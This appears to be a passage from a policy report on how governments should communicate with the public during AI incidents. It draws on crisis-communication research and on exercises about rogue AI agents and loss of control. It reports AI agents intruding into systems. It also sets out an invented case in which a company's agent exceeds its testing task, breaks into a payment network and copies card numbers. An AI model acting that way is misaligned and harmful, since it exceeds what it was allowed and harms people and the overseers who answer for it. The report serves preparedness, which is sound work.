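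General assurances are unlikely to increase trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust in a government project. Their existing trust in government and AI, and their worries about privacy, mattered more.

### Independent investigation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but neither regulates nor promotes the industry, so it can blame the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator in the same report. It can also compel companies to hand over records. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month that gives the facts but not the cause, and takes a year or more to finish the final one.

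An equivalent for AI incidents would need the same power over records, and the right to publish without a minister's approval. OpenAI chose CrowdStrike and METR to review the July intrusion, which was better than no outside review, but a company that picks its reviewers can also limit their questions. Cruise is a partial counterexample, because the law firm it hired criticized the company and Cruise published the findings, though only after it had lost its permits.

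There is some evidence that independent oversight raises trust when the overseers have power. In Slovic's study, the good news that raised trust most was a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

But no investigator can make people believe its findings. Only 34% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll had high trust in certifications of election results, which state and local officials issue through a routine procedure. Politicians have attacked that procedure for years, and a developer or a party with something to lose could attack an AI investigator in the same way. Investigations can also take too long. The BSE inquiry took 30 months, and people can't wait that long to decide whether to keep using a payment system.

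### Trust that is high and trust that is deserved

In 1995, British shoppers who believed Dorrell trusted the government more than its knowledge justified, but in a poll their trust would have looked like a success. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should not simply be more trust but well-placed trust, in which people believe reliable sources and doubt unreliable ones. On that view, a fall in trust after an AI incident can be an improvement if people had trusted too much before.

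*A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) summarises decades of research showing that we trust people who seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to ourselves. Of these, only knowledge and honesty make a statement more likely to be true, so a minister who seems like one of us can win trust without being any more accurate.

A better measure is how often a speaker turns out to be right. A government could publish a list of its past statements about AI incidents alongside what investigators eventually found. If an agency has made 40 claims that it rated about nine in ten likely to be true, about four should have turned out wrong. Fifteen errors would mean it is overconfident, and people would be right to discount its next estimate.

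People can check a safety claim against later events only if the claim is precise enough to turn out wrong. "Our AI systems are safe" is so vague that a minister could defend it after almost any incident. People could compare what happens next with a more precise statement, such as "Outside testers tried 200 times to make this system break into another network, and it did so three times."

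## Who speaks, in what order, and how to correct a statement

A government can build a record of being right only by making statements, and in an emergency it has to make the first ones within hours. Health agencies have published advice on emergency communication since the early 2000s, and disaster researchers have studied warnings for much longer. Governments have prepared far less for an attack by an AI agent.

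### What health agencies advise

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its manual on crisis and emergency risk communication in 2002, soon after the anthrax letters. Its six principles are to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health reproduces the list on a training page, *Principles of Risk Communication*, and explains that being first matters because "the first source of information often becomes the preferred source".

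Officials can much more easily be both quick and accurate if they wait to explain the cause. In 2001, Tommy Thompson instead rushed out an explanation of the first anthrax case.

CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication*, a two-page checklist, warns officials against reassuring people too much. It also asks them to say how they are looking for answers and to give "anticipatory guidance", which tells people what may happen next. If card payments fail, for example, officials could warn that refunds may take days and that fraudsters will start phoning. The checklist's example of a sympathetic statement is "It must be awful to hear we can't answer that question right now". A hospital patient's family might welcome that, but a shopper whose card has failed would probably find it odd.

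The World Health Organization argues in its outbreak guidelines that the first official announcement determines how far the public will trust officials. It also suggests letting prominent critics watch officials make decisions, so that people have to take less on trust. After an AI incident, a government could let a sceptical security researcher sit in on the daily review of the evidence.

Much of this advice is based on experience rather than experiments. WHO's *Emergency risk communication guidance* (2018) describes the organisation's manuals as drawing on expert opinion and lessons from emergencies such as the SARS outbreak. WHO's 2017 guideline gives evidence for its recommendations on trust and uncertainty.

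The guidance also assumes that politicians will let the agency speak. On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned Americans that the coronavirus might severely disrupt their daily lives. She had followed the CDC's principles closely, and she was right. But share prices fell, President Trump was angry, and the White House soon took over the public briefings.

### What a warning has to contain

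Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed the research on public warnings in 1990, and later researchers have mostly kept their list of what a warning should contain. *Key elements of effective warnings*, on the United Nations' disaster reduction website PreventionWeb, lists five elements: who is issuing the warning, what the hazard is and what it could do, where it applies, what to do, and when it starts and ends. The list doesn't include who caused the hazard. If an AI agent has stopped card payments, the hazard for the public is that cards don't work.

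The false missile alert in Hawaii included the hazard and the place but not who sent it or when the missile would arrive, so it is not surprising that people checked with each other first.

Researchers call this checking "milling". Mileti used the word for how people seek and share information after a warning, and PreventionWeb explains that they look to others to interpret the message and decide what to do. Milling is sensible, but it takes time. Before the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, which killed 161 people, many residents heard the sirens but waited for another sign of danger before taking shelter. NIST, the US standards institute, investigated and found no widely accepted standards for emergency communication during tornadoes, so it wrote guidance on sirens and short messages.

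Experiments by Michele Wood, Jeannette Sutton, Mileti and others suggest that people have less need to check a warning when it is complete. Most participants were responding to imagined threats, so the size of the effect in a real emergency is uncertain. American phone alerts were limited to 90 characters until 2019, when the limit rose to 360.

Officials can write most of a warning in advance. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) supplies sentences for many hazards, with blanks for the source, the location and a web address or phone number. A central bank could prepare similar sentences for a payment failure.

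### What governments have rehearsed

The RAND exercise on rogue AI agents is the most detailed rehearsal on record. Smith and colleagues ran it four times, starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players advised the president twice. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, water and power. The players did not learn until the second half, set a week later, that AI agents were responsible and had started taking over factories.

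Besides struggling to determine who was responsible, the players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only some of them, or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug but had to use the government's general list of critical sectors.

Only two of the four groups chose to discuss how the public would react. Before they knew the cause, they focused on preventing panic, although disaster research gives little support to that fear. After learning about the agents, they asked how people might try to defend themselves. Some players wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that the agents could take over. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups wanted a plan for public messages, but they could not agree on what to ask people to do,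 which is the most important part of a warning. They had only two hours, though real officials might not have much more.

Another exercise, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, gave players ambiguous signs that an AI laboratory had lost control of a system, and later gave them signs of foreign interference.

Most proposals for AI emergencies focus on detecting the problem and coordinating a response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how the US government could detect and respond to threats such as loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for AI models and a stronger safety culture at developers. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) calls for diplomatic back-channels and for developers to share more with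 governments, because companies hold most of the relevant data.

The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (February 2026) argued that Australia should get to know AI companies before a crisis and stop relying on arrangements designed for cyberattacks. Seven months later, OpenAI reported its Medicare intrusion to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

The same article calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, and says the plan lists AI security as a potential national disaster. This overstates the contents of the plan, the CPC Central Committee and State Council's *国家突发事件总体应急预案* (overall national emergency response plan) of February 2025. The plan lists AI safety among the things authorities should monitor. Its categories of emergency include cybersecurity incidents but not AI incidents, so officials would probably treat an AI attack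 as a cyberattack.

The Chinese plan requires officials to publish brief information promptly, then their first verified findings and the steps they have taken, and then updates. They should generally hold the first press conference on a serious event within 24 hours and promptly correct false or incomplete information. A warning must state its type and level, the start time, the area it covers, protective measures, and who issued it and when. The plan also tells officials to guide public opinion, and gives the party's propaganda department a role in releasing information on national emergencies. A government can follow this format and still omit facts that embarrass it.

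China also has a September 2025 guide for companies, which sorts AI incidents into four severity levels and sets out how to report them to regulators. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI, the guide does not mention loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes applying the four phases of Chinese emergency management to AI catastrophes.

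In the United States, CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents between agencies and companies. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that in October CISA, NIST and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices, from preparing for such incidents to reporting them.

The closest American guidance on public messages is CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), which the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain helped to produce. It came out ten weeks before the November outages and is for companies whose services fail. The agencies advise companies to say what they know and don't know, to post timestamped updates in one place, even when there is nothing new, and not to begin with reassurance. They recommend openness by default when nobody has attacked the system,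 and more restraint during an attack.

On the first day, though, a company may not know which of the two it is dealing with. When the internet company Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, its engineers first suspected a huge attack, but the cause was a change to a database. Cloudflare's status page had gone down at the same time, and according to an expert in Security Magazine, the breakdown in communication contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

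Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have also been privately planning for a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress. OpenAI said it does not treat such scenarios as inevitable. If a government has not drafted its own statement, the developer's account may be ready first.

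### Who should speak first

The first speaker should be the body that can tell people what to do and keep its promises. If card payments fail, that is the central bank, which can supply banknotes. If hospitals are disrupted, it is the health service. The cyber security agency should explain the cause, since it has the evidence. Ministers are most useful when they announce something only they can decide, such as a guarantee for people's deposits.

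CISA advises companies to have a single spokesperson. Governments can't keep to one spokesperson for long, but they can have one speaker for each subject and one web page for all of them. In November 2026, Mullin, Bis, Rubio, Clayton and Raia answered much the same question within three days, each in different words.

The company that runs the network should report on its service and link to the official page. A developer that recognises its agent should send its records to investigators immediately and can then publish its account. Because many Americans trust federal information only when their own party is in power, the government should give banks, local officials and opposition politicians the same text to pass on.

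### An invented attack on a payment system

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March about four in ten card payments begin to fail across a country. At 11 a.m. the central bank speaks:

> This is the central bank, at 11 a.m. on Monday. Since 9 a.m. about four in ten card payments have failed across the country, but cash machines are working. If your card fails, pay in cash or wait. Do not move your money. No bank or official will ask you to. We do not know the cause yet. We will speak again at 3 p.m., on the radio and on our website, even if we have nothing new.

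This includes four of the five parts of a warning, leaving out only the end time, which nobody knows. A sample line in the Local Government Association's *Mobilise and confirm team*, advice for English councils, begins by calling the event "a cyber security incident". Starting with the services that have failed is safer because it makes no claim about the cause.

By Tuesday morning engineers have restored most payments and read some of the network's logs. The banks have agreed to refund customers.

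> It is 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and about one in ten card payments is still failing. Carry some cash today, and check your account for payments you did not make, which your bank will refund. The network's records show thousands of commands, sent faster than anyone could type. They could have come from people using AI, from an AI agent that nobody told to do this, or from faulty software. People are behind most cyberattacks, so we are checking that possibility first, but we have no proof yet.

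If investigators can estimate how likely each explanation is, the bank can include those estimates in plain words and numbers. The bank has to reach its agreement on refunds before it promises them, because customers will try to claim them the same day.

By Thursday 4 March, investigators know the cause. If they have found the instructions that people gave the agent, the central bank can say:

> Card payments are back to normal. People used an AI agent to attack the network, and we have found the instructions they gave it. The police are looking for them, and we are not naming anybody. Based on what we know today, you do not need to replace your card.

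If a developer's records match the network's logs, the evidence is strong enough to name the company:

> Card payments are back to normal. Company X's AI agent broke into the network while testing a different system for weaknesses. Nobody told it to enter the network, but Company X chose to give it open access to the internet. Company X has now shut the agent down. Based on what we know today, you do not need to replace your card.

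If engineers have found a fault and made it happen again on a test machine, the statement can be firm:

> Card payments are back to normal. Nobody attacked the network, and no AI agent was involved. The network installed an update on Sunday night that made its software repeat the same commands thousands of times. Engineers have removed the update. You do not need to replace your card.

None of these findings contradicts Monday's or Tuesday's statement. The table compares sentences from those two statements with ones a minister might have preferred.

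| Sentence | People directed the agent | Company X's agent went beyond its task | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "About four in ten card payments have failed" | True | True | True |
| "We do not know the cause yet" | True on Monday | True on Monday | True on Monday |
| "Thousands of commands, sent faster than anyone could type" | True | True | True |
| "Hackers have attacked our payment system" | True | False | False |
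| "An AI has attacked us on its own" | False | True | False |
| "This is only a technical fault" | False | False | True |

The sentences in the top half describe what officials have seen or state what they don't know. Each sentence in the bottom half gives one explanation, which could be wrong. Even if a minister chose the right one, it would not help the public buy food on Monday.

Two weeks after the failure, on Monday 15 March, investigators have found more. In the case of Company X, the central bank now has to correct its own advice:

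> On 4 March we said that you did not need to replace your card. That was wrong for about 12,000 people. Company X's agent also copied card numbers from a backup server, which we had not checked when we gave that advice. If you are affected, your bank will post you a new card this week, and you do not need to call anyone or click on a link. Everyone else can keep using their card.

If people had directed the agent, the same correction would work with a few words changed. After a software fault, the statement could instead describe how the network will test its updates.

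### How to correct a statement

The central bank's correction covers what it said, what it now knows, why the answer changed and what people should do differently. Officials often leave out what they said before and why the answer changed. People who remember the old advice then can't tell whether it still applies, and the public has to guess whether the officials were careless, dishonest or short of information. Here the bank was partly careless, because Thursday's statement should have mentioned the unchecked server. The phrase "on what we know today" left room for a change without indicating where it might come from.

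People also find it hard to give up an explanation if nothing replaces it. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but they did this much less when the reports also gave another cause, such as arson. So telling the public "a faulty update made the software repeat its commands" will probably work better than saying only "it was not an AI attack".

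A correction has to reach the people who heard the mistake. After Hawaii's false missile alert, the correction was slow to reach the phones that had received the alert. The governor knew within a few minutes that there was no missile, but he took about 15 minutes to post this and later admitted he hadn't known his Twitter password. Officials should test their accounts and write a false-alarm message before they need them.

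Officials should also leave the old statement on the page, with its time and a note linking to the new one. If they change the text without saying so, reprints of the old version will look like forgeries or the agency will look evasive. They should directly contact foreign governments and news organisations that repeated the mistake, as Spain needed to do after the Madrid bombings. If the mistake harmed a person, the correction should name them as clearly as the accusation did, provided they agree.

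### Faked messages and how to check a real one

Criminals can also impersonate the government during an attack, so an official-looking sender doesn't prove that a message is genuine. In November 2021 a hacker exploited a badly configured FBI website to send thousands of emails from a real FBI address, falsely warning of a cyberattack and blaming an innocent security researcher. In January 2024 somebody took over the X account of the US financial markets regulator and announced that it had approved Bitcoin funds, a day before it did. AI makes such fakes easier to produce, and criminals can now use a clone of a minister's voice to issue a false evacuation order.

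*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who speaks to the public when false messages flood their feeds. Advising people to check a message through a second channel they choose themselves is better than telling them to look closely for flaws, because good fakes no longer have obvious ones. They can type in the government's web address, ring the number on their bank card or turn on the radio to see whether the message is there too. People check with others before acting anyway, so this advice directs them to a reliable source.

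A government can make this easier in a few ways:

- announce now, while nothing is wrong, that every real emergency statement will appear on one web page and on named radio stations;
- put a short reference number on each statement, so that people can find the matching text on that page;
- promise never to ask for passwords, payments or transfers in an emergency message;
- add a digital signature, which news organisations and banks can check automatically.

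A forger can copy a reference number, so the number only helps people who look it up on the official page and compare the text. Few people will check a signature themselves, but a newsroom that does can catch a fake before broadcasting it.

All of this fails if the attack has taken down the website or the phone network. In one run of the RAND exercise, players pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The Crisis Response Journal recommends preparing face-to-face and analogue communication, and planning for the period before anyone has confirmed that AI is involved. If payments fail, bank branches and post offices could put up the central bank's latest statement, marked with its time, and take down the old one.

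### What officials may withhold, and for how long

Publishing some details can help an attacker. CISA and its partners advise companies to avoid compromising an investigation, encouraging further attacks or prompting attackers to change tactics. These are good reasons to withhold information, but each justifies withholding less than officials may like to think.

During a live investigation, a government can justify withholding which server the police are watching, but it can seldom justify hiding that payments have failed or that an AI agent may be involved, because the attacker already knows both.

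If other networks have the same weakness, publishing how the agent got in could help somebody else use it. Officials can warn the operators of those networks privately and publish once the weakness is repaired. They can't wait long if attackers are already using it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days before publishing, but only seven if attackers are exploiting the flaw. Long delays are even less useful when AI tools can find weaknesses quickly.

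The risk that others will copy an attack is a reason to withhold the exact instructions that made an agent effective, but a weak reason to hide the event, since they can't copy the attack without knowing how it worked.

The attacker may also be an AI agent that reads the news. No published case appears to involve an agent that changed course after reading about itself, but officials should assume that this attacker could. They should not announce which connections they will cut next or which traces revealed the agent. They can still give advice that doesn't help it, such as telling people to carry cash.

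Before withholding a detail, officials should be able to answer four questions:

1. Who could use this detail to do harm, and how?
2. Can people protect themselves without it?
3. What event will make it safe to publish, and on what date will someone outside the investigation review the decision if that event hasn't happened?
4. Can officials keep it back without saying anything false?

If officials can't name a harm in answer to the first question, they should publish. If people need the detail to protect themselves, officials should publish at least the part they need. Seven days is a reasonable first limit on withholding a detail, and the outside reviewer should have to agree to each extension. Officials should say that they are holding something back, and why. They could honestly say, without revealing much, "We know how the agent got in and will explain once other networks have closed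 the gap."

| Detail from the payment attack | What to do | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Which payments are failing | Publish | At once |
| The weakness the agent used | Tell other networks privately | When they have repaired it |
| The server the police are watching | Withhold | When the police have seized it or the attackers have left |
| The exact instructions to the agent | Withhold, but describe them in general terms | Only if an outside reviewer finds that they no longer help attackers |
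| That the network ignored a warning last year | Publish | As soon as investigators have confirmed it |

Officials who want to delay information for fear of panic fail the first question, because they haven't identified an attacker or a way an attacker could use it. If they fear a run on the banks, they can identify a harm, but it justifies a delay of hours, not days.

By the same test, Australia's government could have announced the Medicare intrusion as soon as staff closed the weakness, without describing how the agent got in.
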